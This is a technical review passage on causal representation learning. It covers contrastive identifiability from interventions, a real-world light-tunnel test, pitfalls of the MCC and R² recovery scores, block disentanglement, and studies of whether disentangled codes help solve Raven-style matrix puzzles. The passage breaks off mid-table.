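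Zaliaduonis and colleagues tried two remedies. The first draws the random candidates only from scenes that share the fixed factor, so the model cannot use that factor to find the partner. The resulting $R^2$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 for all five mixing functions, a clear gain for four of them but a drop for the fifth, which had scored 0.72. In theory, this remedy makes the true geometry one of the best solutions, though not the only one, and applying it exactly requires knowing the fixed factor. The second remedy uses encoders designed to invert the particular mixing function. These scored between 0.88 and 1.00 with the standard loss, but designing them required knowing that function.

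For photographs, the nearest equivalent is a network whose architecture suits images. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network classified images more accurately than a vision transformer, which did better than a plain network without built-in image structure. The gap between the convolutional and plain networks widened when the augmentations did not include cropping. These results fit the theory but do not test it directly, because nobody knows the true factors of these photographs.

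Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, uses the amount of variation to identify each factor. Suppose augmentation jitters a shape's horizontal and vertical position around a stable average, with variances $e^{s}$ and $e^{2s}$, where $s$ is a recorded strength that differs from image to image. At $s = 0$ both variances are 1, and the sum and difference of the two positions are as independent as the positions themselves. At any other strength the variances differ, so the sum and difference are correlated, for the same reason as with the two labelled collections of ball pictures. Only the original coordinates stay independent at every strength.

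Smith proved that if each factor's variance responds differently to the strengths, a Gaussian model of this kind identifies each factor individually, up to order, scale and shift. In experiments on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the method improved the match between coordinates and factors even when Smith did not specify which augmentation belonged to which coordinate. However, the augmentations targeted factors that Smith already knew.

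## Contrasting interventions: a causal method and its test on a real optical experiment

Collections of pictures taken under different interventions can in principle reveal both the factors and the causal graph, which shows which factors cause which. None of the theorems on paired views recovers this graph. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem based on this idea and introduces a contrastive training method. Other researchers later tested the method on real photographs with known factors.

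The method trains on one ordinary collection of pictures and, for each factor, at least one collection produced by intervening on that factor alone. The method does not need labels showing which factor each intervention changed. The factors follow a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise, as in the example of the ball on the ramp. The mixing function $g$ can be almost any smooth function that maps different scenes to different pictures.

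Separate collections are easier to obtain than the data used in *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). That method learns from pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after an intervention. For the ball, each pair would show where a particular ball stopped and where it would have stopped, after the same random bumps, if it had been larger. Software can produce such pairs by altering a scene, but a physical experiment usually can't. Buchholz and colleagues need only one set of pictures of ordinary balls and another of balls whose sizes somebody changed.

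### Why a classifier reveals the factors

Let $p_0$ be the distribution of the ordinary collection and $p_1$ the distribution after one intervention. Both collections use the same mixing function, so for a picture $x$ of the scene $z$,

$$\log p_k(x) = \log p_k(z) + \log v(x), \qquad k = 0, 1.$$

The term $v(x)$ comes from the Jacobian of $g$, its matrix of partial derivatives, and corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around the scene. Because $v(x)$ depends on the picture but not on the collection, subtracting one equation from the other removes it, however complicated $g$ is.

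On the ramp, the ordinary position is $z_p = 2z_s + u_p$, where the noise has variance 1. Suppose that somebody now places the balls by hand, ignoring their size, at positions with mean 1 and variance 1. The mechanisms for size and colour stay the same, so their densities cancel too, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \tfrac12 (z_p - 2z_s)^2 - \tfrac12 (z_p - 1)^2 .$$

A ball of size 1 ordinarily stops near position 2. If it lies at position 0 and the collections are of equal size, the log-odds that somebody placed it there are $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, which is a probability of 0.82. At position 2 the log-odds are $-0.5$ and the probability is 0.38. The best possible classifier outputs these log-odds, so it must extract some information about size and position from the pixels.

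For an intervention on any factor $z_t$ that cuts it off from its causes, the log-odds have the form

$$c - \tfrac12\lambda^2 z_t^2 + \eta\lambda z_t + \tfrac12 (s \cdot z)^2 .$$

Here $\lambda$ is one divided by the standard deviation of the new noise, $\eta$ is the shift in its mean, and $s \cdot z$ is the noise value that would have produced $z_t$ under the old mechanism. The vector $s$ has non-zero entries only for $z_t$ and its direct causes, so it encodes the arrows that point to $z_t$ in the causal graph.

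Buchholz and colleagues build this formula into the network. An encoder turns a picture into a code $\hat z$, and the last layer computes

$$\alpha - \beta \hat z_t^2 + \gamma \hat z_t + (w \cdot \hat z)^2$$

with learnable coefficients. They train one such classifier per intervention, and all the classifiers share the encoder. The vectors $w$ then give an estimate of the causal graph. One penalty on these vectors is zero only if the graph has no cycles, and another favours graphs with few arrows.

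Adding a collection that shifts the mean size by 1 makes it easier to see how several classifiers together determine the factors. The log-odds for that collection are $z_s - \tfrac12$, which gives the size directly. The log-odds for position, multiplied out, are $z_p(1 - 2z_s) + 2z_s^2 - \tfrac12$. Someone who knew all the coefficients could substitute the size and solve for the position, unless the size were exactly one half.

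The real learner does not know the coefficients, so the proof instead uses the fact that the squared terms in each log-odds function involve at most two directions in the space of factors, and only one if the factor has no causes. Buchholz and colleagues start with the factors that have no causes and work down the causal order to show that any model that fits all the collections recovers the factors up to a linear map. They then remove the remaining ambiguity by extending an earlier result by Squires and colleagues for linear mixing functions.

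### What the theorem guarantees

If every intervention cuts its target off from the target's causes, the model recovers each factor up to order and scale. This is stronger than component-wise identifiability, which also allows nonlinear distortions. The model also recovers the causal graph, the strengths of its arrows (up to the same rescaling) and the target of each intervention.

Requiring an intervention to change only one mechanism rules out a rotated code. With the two labelled collections of independent Gaussian factors, a change in the means alone left the rotation undetermined. Here, a rotated code would turn a shift in colour into a shift in two independent coordinates at once, which no intervention on a single coordinate can produce.

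Softer interventions, such as covering the ramp in felt, give a weaker result. The model still recovers the factors up to a linear map and, in most cases, which factors directly or indirectly cause which others. It cannot recover the individual factors or the full graph, even if the mixing function is linear. If every intervention on a factor with causes changes only that factor's noise and leaves its dependence on its causes intact, the model cannot recover any of the causal relations, because any causal graph fits the data.

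The theorem excludes interventions that fix a factor at a constant, although these are the textbook kind. If two factors are independent and Gaussian, and two interventions each set one of them to 0, the scenes in the intervened collections all lie on two lines. Buchholz and colleagues construct a nonlinear distortion that changes nothing on or near these lines and rearranges the scenes elsewhere without changing their density. The distorted factors fit all three collections exactly as well as the true ones. Fixing every ball at position 0 would therefore be less informative than placing the balls at random.

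The Gaussian assumption is also needed. In another counterexample, two factors are uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, and an intervention widens the range of one of them to $[-3, 3]$. A model with a causal link between the factors and a model without one both reproduce every collection.

### Tests on artificial data

When the data met the assumptions, the method worked well. Buchholz and colleagues drew random causal graphs over five or ten factors and mixed the factors with a randomly initialised neural network. With 10,000 samples per collection, the MCC was between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for a variational autoencoder. In graphs with about 10 to 19 arrows, the method made between 1.0 and 3.6 errors on average, counting a reversed arrow as two. However, the experimenters used the expected number of arrows to decide which learned weights to count as arrows, and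 a user with real data would not have that number.

Another test used small rendered pictures of two, five or ten balls, whose coordinates were the factors. The MCC was 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten. Violating the Gaussian assumption had a limited effect. In one setting with five factors, the MCC was 0.97 with Gaussian noise, 0.96 with uniform noise and 0.89 with exponential noise. The counterexample for uniform noise may therefore be rarer in practice than in theory.

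A more serious weakness appeared when the interventions did not shift the mean. In a test with a linear mixing function and no shifts, the version with a neural-network encoder had an MCC of 0.05. The theorem still applies in this case, but training often fails to find the right solution. Without a shift, the log-odds for a single factor depend only on $z^2$, so the classifier cannot distinguish $z$ from $-z$. A closer look at ten factors without shifts showed that the network had essentially learned $|z|$ instead of $z$. The correlation between a symmetric variable and its absolute value is zero, which explains the low MCC even though the code contained everything about the factor except its sign.

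### The light tunnel

Researchers mostly test CRL methods on synthetic data generated to fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. Their light tunnel is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers between them. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the polarisers. These five inputs are the true factors, and the photographs are the observations.

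The physics is simple. The pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights, except where the image is overexposed. Together, the polarisers let through a share of the light that varies as

$$\beta_0 + \cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2),$$

with a small constant $\beta_0$ for the light that leaks through even when they are at right angles. Turning one polariser by 60 degrees relative to the other thus removes about three quarters of the light. This share depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polariser frames form a halo at the edge of the image that shows each angle separately. A small network trained with the true inputs as labels predicted them with an $R^2$ of 0.976 on new photographs, so the photographs do contain the information.

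To test the contrastive method, Gamella and colleagues drew the five inputs from a linear Gaussian causal model. They took 10,000 photographs under ordinary conditions and another 10,000 under an intervention on each input, for a total of 60,000. As a control, they trained a simple neural network to imitate the tunnel and used it to produce noise-free pictures from the same inputs.

On the simulated pictures the method reached an MCC of 0.891, and its causal graph had 2.0 errors. On the real photographs the MCC was 0.285 and the graph had 7.6 errors on average. Five training runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs. Poor hyperparameter choices alone do not explain the weak results, since none of the 54 combinations tested brought a recovery score above 0.36.

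What defeated the method? Gamella and colleagues blame noise. The lights flicker about 2,000 times a second, the camera adds noise of its own, and the strength of both effects depends on the polariser angles. The same inputs therefore do not always give the same photograph, and the noise is not of the simple additive kind that the theory can accommodate. With noise, the volume term no longer cancels exactly, and the ratio of the densities becomes an average over all the scenes that could have produced the photograph:

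$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_0(z \mid x)}\left[\frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}\right].$$

However, the supervised result suggests that a photograph closely determines the inputs, which would leave few scenes to average over. The ideal classifier should then be much the same with and without noise. The paper's other explanation, that noise makes the interventions statistically harder to detect and so harder to learn from, is therefore more plausible. The simulator also smooths out some of the fine detail in the halo, so noise is not the only difference between the two sets of pictures.

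Gamella and colleagues describe the interventions as adding a constant to the mean of the target. The theorem for single factors also requires an intervention to cut the target off from its causes. A shift alone would guarantee recovery only up to a linear map, which might explain why the simulated score stayed below 0.9. It cannot explain the drop to 0.285, because the simulated pictures came from the same inputs.

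### Two other methods in the tunnel

Yao and colleagues' (2024) multiview method learns what different measurements of the same scene have in common. Its guarantee, like the theorem on content and style, covers the shared factors as a block. Gamella and colleagues paired the photographs with three other kinds of measurement: a group of light and current sensors, which respond only to the three colours, and a separate angle sensor for each of the two polarisers.

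The method recovered the colours fairly well from the photographs and the light sensors. With the best hyperparameters found in a search, the $R^2$ was about 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.89 for blue. This was unexpected, because different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the method. The method failed on the angles, even though its assumptions hold there and the sensor readings are almost perfect copies of the factors. Most of the average scores for the shared angle lay between 0.2 and 0.5. The angle sensor's encoder learned its simple task, but the image encoder did not learn to detect the angle. The same image encoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained with labels, so its architecture was adequate and the training signal was probably at fault.

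CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues (2022), learns from sequences labelled with the factor that was deliberately changed at each step. Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps in which, for example, the green light followed the red one and the blue light followed the green one. In a successful code, each factor can be predicted well from its own group of coordinates and poorly from the others. The average $R^2$ for the right groups was only 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the highest value for a wrong group was above 0.6 in both cases. Gamella and colleagues left out a step of the original procedure that uses the true factors to select a model, though scores taken during training did not suggest that this mattered.

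Gamella and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a method with a valid theorem can fail. Its assumptions may be wrong for the data, or training may not find the solution the theorem describes. The contrastive method succeeded on simulated pictures and failed on real ones, which suggests that its assumptions about the mixing function don't hold for the real pictures. The other two methods did about equally badly on both, so imperfect training, too little data or an unsuitable architecture could be responsible. Before drawing these conclusions, Gamella and colleagues reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods.

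The tunnel experiment tests the step from factors to photographs. It doesn't test whether real causes follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, because a computer drew the inputs from an invented causal model. Negative results are also more informative than positive ones, because a method that fails on five factors in a controlled chamber will probably struggle elsewhere, while one that succeeds there might still fail on a street scene.

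Gamella and colleagues corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-authored the multiview method, and colleagues. They clarified that different inputs do produce different photographs, which is necessary for any method to recover every input. They also fixed an incorrect statement about the multiview method's $R^2$ scores, and now explain that factors outside the shared block can have high scores simply because they are correlated with factors inside it. Neither correction changes the poor recovery of the polariser angles.

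### How recovery scores mislead

Nearly all this evidence rests on the MCC and $R^2$, and both can be misleading. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on CRL and the related problem of nonlinear independent component analysis. The MCC was the main score in 25 of them and $R^2$ in nine. To test the scores, they constructed codes with known faults, so that chance variation in training could not affect the result.

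Correlated factors are the most relevant problem for causal work, since causes and effects are usually correlated. Suppose that two factors with equal variance have correlation $\rho$, and that each coordinate of the code equals one factor plus $\varepsilon$ times the other. In this two-factor version of an example by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC is

$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}} .$$

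With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, each coordinate is a heavy mixture of both factors. The MCC is 0.78 if the factors are independent, but the same code scores 0.98 at a correlation of 0.89, which is the correlation between size and position on the ramp. Correlation can also bias the score downwards. The code rotated by 45 degrees scores 0.71 for independent factors but only 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9.

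The MCC can also be high when factors are missing. When Joshi and colleagues kept one factor out of ten and discarded the rest, the MCC was a perfect 1.0, because the average included only the pairs that could be formed. It fell to about 0.65 when they spread each factor over ten coordinates, although every factor remained fully recoverable.

Small samples cause trouble as well. The MCC searches for the best match among many coordinates, and some coordinates will correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the code had half as many coordinates as there were samples. They recommend distrusting the MCC whenever this ratio exceeds about 0.1, but their own approximation for the chance level,

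$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples, does not depend on the ratio alone. It gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples but only 0.11 for 500 coordinates and 1,000 samples. The absolute number of samples seems to matter more than their rule suggests. A practical safeguard, which they also recommend, is to score a random code of the same size and report the result.

For correlated factors they prefer $R^2$, which barely reacts to the correlation or to chance matches, although it cannot detect linear mixing.

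The tunnel results hold up against most of this criticism. With five coordinates and thousands of photographs, chance matches would add only a few hundredths to the MCC. Correlations among the inputs may have inflated the score of 0.891 on simulated data, but the estimated graph was also nearly right, which is separate evidence that the method recovered the factors. The low score on real photographs could reflect mixing of the factors as well as lost information, but either way the unstable graphs show that the method failed at its causal task.

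### Recovering a block from less precise interventions

Few real interventions change exactly one factor and cut it off from its causes. A robot that moves its elbow, for example, usually moves its wrist a little too. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studies what can still be recovered when interventions need not cut factors off from their causes, affect several unknown factors at once, and do not come in matched pairs. It also does not assume a linear Gaussian model. Without that assumption, the strongest earlier results it describes, including those of Varıcı and colleagues (2025), guarantee recovery of single factors but require two different interventions on each.

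Their theorem recovers the active block, the set of all factors that at least one intervention changes. It uses the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the factors. A factor that neither belongs to the targets of an intervention nor directly causes one of them does not appear in the log-odds, so its entry in the gradient is zero. In the ramp example, the two gradients, with entries for size and position, are

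$$(1,\ 0) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(-2(z_p - 2z_s),\ 1 - 2z_s\big)$$

for the interventions on size and position respectively. Neither has an entry for colour.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the block must contain every direct cause of its members. This rules out intervening on position alone, because size would then enter the log-odds from outside the block. Second, the gradients must span the block for almost every scene, which the two gradients above do unless the size is exactly one half. If there is enough independent data, the number of factors is known and the code reconstructs the pictures perfectly, then confining the gradients to the right number of coordinates makes those coordinates an invertible function of the active block. For the ball, these coordinates would determine size and position jointly and contain no information about colour beyond what size and position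 already imply.

Acartürk and colleagues obtain the gradients through contrastive training. They compress the pictures, train classifiers to distinguish the collections, and differentiate the classifiers' outputs. They then train an autoencoder to encode the compressed pictures, penalising any gradient outside the designated coordinates. Unlike the classifiers of Buchholz and colleagues, these need no special last layer, because their outputs do not have to be quadratic.

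They tried this approach on a simulated robot arm with six joints, seen by two cameras. In one experiment they met the stricter assumptions by using matched pairs of interventions on single joints, with an objective designed for that case. The mean squared error ranged from 0.015 to 0.217 squared radians, or typical errors of about 7 to 27 degrees. For every joint, the error was smaller than that of RoboPEPP, a supervised method, trained with labels for 1 per cent of the data. With labels for 5 per cent, about 6,500 poses, RoboPEPP was better on four joints and marginally worse on two. With all the labels, its errors were far smaller. The CRL method used no labels in training, but the evaluation used 1,000 labelled examples to set the scale of each coordinate.

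The other experiment was more realistic and violated the conditions of the block theorem. The data were continuous videos in which the arm moved mainly one joint but also disturbed the others, and the code had more coordinates than the arm had joints. The classifiers learned to tell the first half of each video from the second. The table shows how well a nonlinear regression predicted the active joints from the designated block and from the whole code.

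| Weight of the penalty | $R^2$ from the block (code of 16 coordinates) | $R^2$ from the whole code (16 coordinates) | $R^2$ from the block (code of 32 coordinates) | $R^2$ from the whole code (32 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The penalty moved most of the available information into the block but made the code as a whole somewhat worse. Training without the penalty is a weak baseline, because nothing in it pushes the network to use particular coordinates. Even so, the block did about equally well with 8, 12, 16 and 32 coordinates in the code, which is encouraging for applications where nobody knows the true number of factors, although the user still has to know the size of the active block.

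An $R^2$ of about 0.6 for a block is modest. It does not show that any joint has its own coordinate, and the theorem does not guarantee that one does. The pictures were also computer renderings, without the flicker and camera noise of the light tunnel, so the experiment does not show whether such classifiers can detect interventions in real photographs.

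## Matrix puzzles: 360 learned representations tested on abstract reasoning

Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) trained 360 encoders and tested how quickly other networks learned to solve visual puzzles from the encoders' codes. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* became the best-known evidence that disentangled codes help with later tasks. Researchers had mostly taken this benefit for granted, according to the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference.

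### How the puzzles work

The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and picks it from several candidates. To do this, they have to infer a rule from the first two rows and apply it to the third, where the pictures look different. The relation between pictures carries over, so the puzzles test analogy in Gentner's sense.

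In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues generated over a million such matrices by computer. Their rules included progression, where a size or number increases along the row, and logical operations such as XOR. Van Steenkiste and colleagues used only one kind of rule, in which one or more factors have the same value along a row. They also made new pictures, because computing a disentanglement score requires knowing the factors in each picture.

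Some of their puzzles use dSprites, the images of simple flat shapes. They dropped orientation, since a rotated square can look unchanged, and added colours for the shape and the background. The other puzzles use 3dshapes, pictures of an object in a room with six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, shape, size and viewing angle.

To make a puzzle, a program picks one, two or three factors to hold constant within each row and draws a value of each for every row. It draws the remaining (free) factors at random. A free factor may stay constant in one of the first two rows, but not in both. The program makes each of the five wrong answers by taking the right answer, redrawing the free factors and changing one of the fixed ones, so each wrong answer breaks the rule in only one factor.

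### One puzzle by hand

The table describes an invented 3dshapes puzzle that follows this recipe. Sizes and angles run from 1 to 4.

| Factor | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | red, green, blue | pink, pink, orange | pink, red, ? |
| Wall colour | yellow, yellow, yellow | green, green, green | blue, blue, ? |
| Object colour | red, blue, red | orange, orange, orange | purple, purple, ? |
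| Shape | cube, cube, cube | ball, ball, ball | cylinder, cylinder, ? |
| Size | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 1, ? |
| Viewing angle | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, ? |

The six candidates are:

| | Floor colour | Wall colour | Object colour | Shape | Size | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | blue | purple | cylinder | 3 | 3 |
| B | yellow | blue | purple | cube | 2 | 1 |
| C | orange | blue | green | cylinder | 2 | 1 |
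| D | pink | red | purple | cylinder | 1 | 1 |
| E | green | blue | red | cylinder | 4 | 2 |
| F | blue | blue | orange | ball | 3 | 1 |

The third row alone is not enough to identify the rule, because its two pictures share four factors and the rule can involve at most three. The same four factors are constant in row 2, but object colour varies in row 1, so the rule fixes wall colour, shape and viewing angle. The answer must therefore show a cylinder in front of a blue wall from angle 1, which is C. Anyone who wrongly included object colour in the rule, in place of one of the other three factors, would choose A, B or D.

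### The network that scores the answers

Van Steenkiste and colleagues solved the puzzles with the Wild Relation Network (WReN), which Barrett and colleagues had designed for their own matrices. (Its name honours Mary Wild, who worked on the original test with Raven, her husband.) For each candidate $a$ it computes the score

$$s(a) = f\Big(\sum_{e,\,e' \in E} g(e, e')\Big),$$

where $E$ contains the codes of the eight given pictures and of the candidate. A small network $g$ compares two pictures at a time, and a second network $f$ turns the sum of these comparisons into a score. The candidate with the highest score wins. In the original design, each code also carries a label for the picture's place in the grid, without which the network could not tell which pictures share a row.

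Because WReN receives and scores one candidate at a time, it also cannot find the answer by comparing the candidates with each other. In the puzzle above, one could find C this way without looking at the grid, because it is the only candidate with the most common wall colour, shape and viewing angle.

A disentangled code should make the task of $g$ easier. For example, if hues are written as numbers, two pictures might share a wall hue of 0.6 but have objects with hues 0.2 and 0.9. A disentangled code gives $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.9)$, where the first coordinate is the same. A code that stores the difference and the sum of the hues gives $(0.4,\ 0.8)$ and $(-0.3,\ 1.5)$. Both coordinates differ, and $g$ has to learn that adding them gives 1.2 each time. A network can learn this, but it needs examples, so disentanglement should speed up learning more than it raises the final accuracy.

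### 360 encoders and 3,600 reasoning networks

The encoders came from four families of variational autoencoder, all with codes of ten numbers. Each family encourages disentanglement differently. β-VAE limits how much information the code can carry, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates, and DIP-VAE pushes the coordinates to be uncorrelated. Two of the families had two variants, which made six methods. Training each method with six settings, five random seeds and two sets of pictures gave $6 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 360$ encoders.

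Van Steenkiste and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained ten WReNs on each encoder's codes, for a total of 3,600 WReNs. Each WReN trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 newly generated puzzles per step. They measured the encoders' disentanglement with five scores and calculated how well each score's ranking of the encoders matched the ranking by puzzle accuracy.

In a preliminary experiment, WReNs that learned from raw pixels often got stuck at chance accuracy, while those given the true factors did well after few steps. With the pretrained encoders, average accuracy reached about 80 per cent on dSprites and 90 per cent on 3dshapes, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Most of the improvement came in the first 20,000 steps.

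During those steps, the networks with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate. The FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By 100,000 steps the link with disentanglement had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. Given enough puzzles, a network can apparently learn to untangle a code, but it cannot restore information that the encoder has lost. Consistent with this, lower reconstruction error helped mainly the less accurate half of the networks. (Van Steenkiste and colleagues advise caution here, because the split into halves itself depends on accuracy.)

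### Why modularity predicted success

Of the five scores, BetaVAE and FactorVAE tracked early accuracy most closely, followed by DCI Disentanglement. The other two, the mutual information gap and SAP, were only weakly related to early accuracy.

The three better predictors mostly measure modularity, meaning that each coordinate depends on only one factor. The two weaker ones mostly measure compactness, meaning that each factor occupies only one or a few coordinates. A modular code that stores the wall colour twice is not compact, and its mutual information gap, which compares the two most informative coordinates for each factor, is zero for wall colour. This duplication does no harm in the puzzle, because both coordinates stay constant when the wall colour does. A coordinate that mixes wall colour with object colour is worse, because it changes with the object's colour even when the wall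 colour is constant.

The correlation is also strong because the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are based on a task that is nearly the same as the puzzle. That task holds one factor fixed, varies all the others and tests whether the fixed factor can be identified from the codes. The two scores may therefore predict success on this rule better than they would on others.

### Faster learning of a single rule

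The rule "same value along the row" only requires checking for equality, so a representation may distort each factor in any invertible way without making the rule harder to state. A rule such as "size increases in equal steps" would also depend on the order and spacing of the values. None of the puzzles requires the solver to transfer a relation from one attribute to another, such as from colour to size.

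The study doesn't test generalisation to new situations either, because the same program made the training and test puzzles. Hardly any puzzles repeat, but their pictures do. The 3dshapes puzzles use $10^3 \times 4^3 = 64{,}000$ different pictures. In 20,000 steps a network receives 640,000 puzzles with 14 pictures each, so each picture appears about 140 times on average. The few-sample regime described by van Steenkiste and colleagues is large by human standards.

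Results from Barrett and colleagues gave reason to doubt that WReN would generalise to unfamiliar material. When they trained it on matrices with only the lower half of the range of colours and sizes, it solved 69 per cent of new puzzles from that half and 17 per cent of puzzles from the upper half, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Those networks learned from pixels, so the result does not show whether disentangled codes would have helped.

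The study provides only indirect evidence for causal representation learning. The encoders learned by reconstruction rather than contrastive training, the factors had no causal relations, and no theorem guaranteed that the encoders would recover them. The evidence is also correlational because Van Steenkiste and colleagues did not vary disentanglement alone, so some other property of the more disentangled codes could explain the faster learning.

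### Supervision from pairs, and joint training

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) came closer to a causal method in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They trained on pairs of pictures that share some factors and differ in others, and they interpret each pair as the result of an intervention on a random subset of the factors. Their theorem assumes that the factors are independent and the mixing function is smooth and invertible. It guarantees that the factors can be recovered component-wise if the learner is given the number of factors that change in each pair, but not which ones. For the ball on the ramp, one pair might share colour and size, and another colour and position. Colour is the only factor that both pairs share, and such overlaps single out each factor.

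In practice their method, Ada-GVAE, also estimates the number of changed factors. It encodes both pictures and measures how much each coordinate differs between them. Coordinates that differ by less than the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences count as shared, and the method replaces each shared coordinate's two values with their average before reconstructing the pictures. If four coordinates differ by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 3.9, the midpoint is 2.0 and only the last counts as changed.

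Locatello, Poole and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment on 3dshapes with these encoders. The ones that reconstructed the pairs better led to higher puzzle accuracy, but again only early in training. All the encoders compared were Ada-GVAEs, so the comparison does not show how much the pairs helped. In practice, one can choose a good encoder by its reconstruction loss, without knowing the true factors.

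Sahu, Basioti and Pavlovic (2021) trained the encoder and the reasoning network together in *DAReN*. Their system selects the coordinates that vary least within each row and averages them along the row, which builds the puzzle's only rule into the encoder. It chooses an answer by comparing how much each coordinate varies in the first two rows with how much it varies in each possible third row. The table gives puzzle accuracy in per cent, with the FactorVAE score (out of 100) in brackets.

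| Pictures | Encoder trained first, then WReN | Encoder and WReN trained together | DAReN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites with colours | 80.0 (44.0) | 85.7 (65.1) | 86.5 (77.0) |
| 3dshapes | 90.0 (84.5) | 98.3 (91.3) | 99.2 (98.4) |
| Photographs of a robot arm | 61.6 (57.8) | 72.2 (65.0) | 74.3 (75.8) |

The last two columns suggest a weaker link between disentanglement and reasoning than the close one Sahu and colleagues infer from these results. On the coloured dSprites, DAReN raised the disentanglement score by 12 points over ordinary joint training but raised accuracy by less than one point, well within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement came from training the two parts together, and the jointly trained systems also had more training steps on the puzzles.

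### A contrastive rival

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) pose the most serious challenge to the 2019 conclusion in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They used the same puzzles to compare 360 disentangling autoencoders with 360 encoders trained by BYOL, a contrastive method that pulls together the codes of two augmented views and needs no random candidates. They trained five WReNs and five Transformers on each model's codes, 7,200 reasoning networks in all, for 10,000 steps each.

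BYOL's codes were much less disentangled than the autoencoders' but worked slightly better. With WReN, the best BYOL encoder reached 87.1 per cent on 3dshapes and 72.2 per cent on dSprites, compared with 84.8 and 68.7 per cent for the best autoencoder. The Transformers also did better with BYOL. On a disentanglement score from 0 to 1, the best BYOL encoder for 3dshapes had 0.13 and the best autoencoder had 0.60.

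The best predictor of accuracy was how well a linear classifier could read the factors from the code, which Nai and colleagues call informativeness. The 2019 study also measured this, but its classifier read the codes less well, which made informativeness look less important. Among the autoencoders, more disentangled codes also tended to be more informative. When Nai and colleagues compared autoencoders with similar informativeness, disentanglement made only a small difference to accuracy, and only in the first 2,000 steps.

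The format of a code still seems to matter. A more powerful classifier could read the factors from nearly all the codes, but its accuracy was a poor predictor of which codes would work well. What seems to help is being able to recover the factors almost linearly, and the theorems on contrastive pairs guarantee linear recovery under their assumptions. However, the BYOL codes had between 32 and 256 coordinates and the autoencoders' codes had only ten, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disentanglement.

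Separate coordinates may not help when there are very few training puzzles. In *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024) trained reasoning networks on 500 examples. Networks using codes from five weakly supervised disentangling methods, including a version of Ada-GVAE, reached 18 to 20 per cent accuracy, barely above chance. Networks using the paper's own code, which spreads each factor over many coordinates so that a known linear operation can approximately recover it, reached 36 per cent.

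All these results are historical and come from small networks and simple pictures. There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026. Newer work on Raven-style puzzles addresses different questions. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) compares WReN with three other networks and relates their success to how they represent the rules rather than the factors. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) separates perception from reasoning, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for poor out-of-distribution generalisation. It also warns that extensive training on large sets of matrices makes it hard to tell generalisation from skill at one task.

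## Learning visual analogies by contrasting relations

The experiments on matrix puzzles compared different representations of the pictures. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) instead varied the wrong answer choices. Its networks learned from pixels, with no disentangling or causal objective, but they still learned to transfer a relation from one attribute to another, for example from the number of shapes to the colour of lines. This is closer to analogy in Gentner's sense than checking whether a value stays constant along a row.

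### Four relations and seven domains

Each problem has two rows. The source row has three panels that follow one of four relations: progression or the logical relations XOR, OR and AND. The target row has two panels and a gap, and the network must choose which of four candidate panels completes the row with the same relation. A relation can apply to any of seven attributes, which Hill and colleagues call domains: the type and colour of lines, and the type, colour, size, number and position of shapes. Each domain has ten possible values, and irrelevant domains vary freely.

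In an invented example, the source panels contain 2, 3 and 4 shapes, a progression in number. The target row concerns line colour, with grey levels from 1 to 10. Its first panel has lines at levels 2 and 4, and its second has lines at levels 4 and 6.

| Candidate | Grey levels of its lines | Relation that it completes |
|---|---|---|
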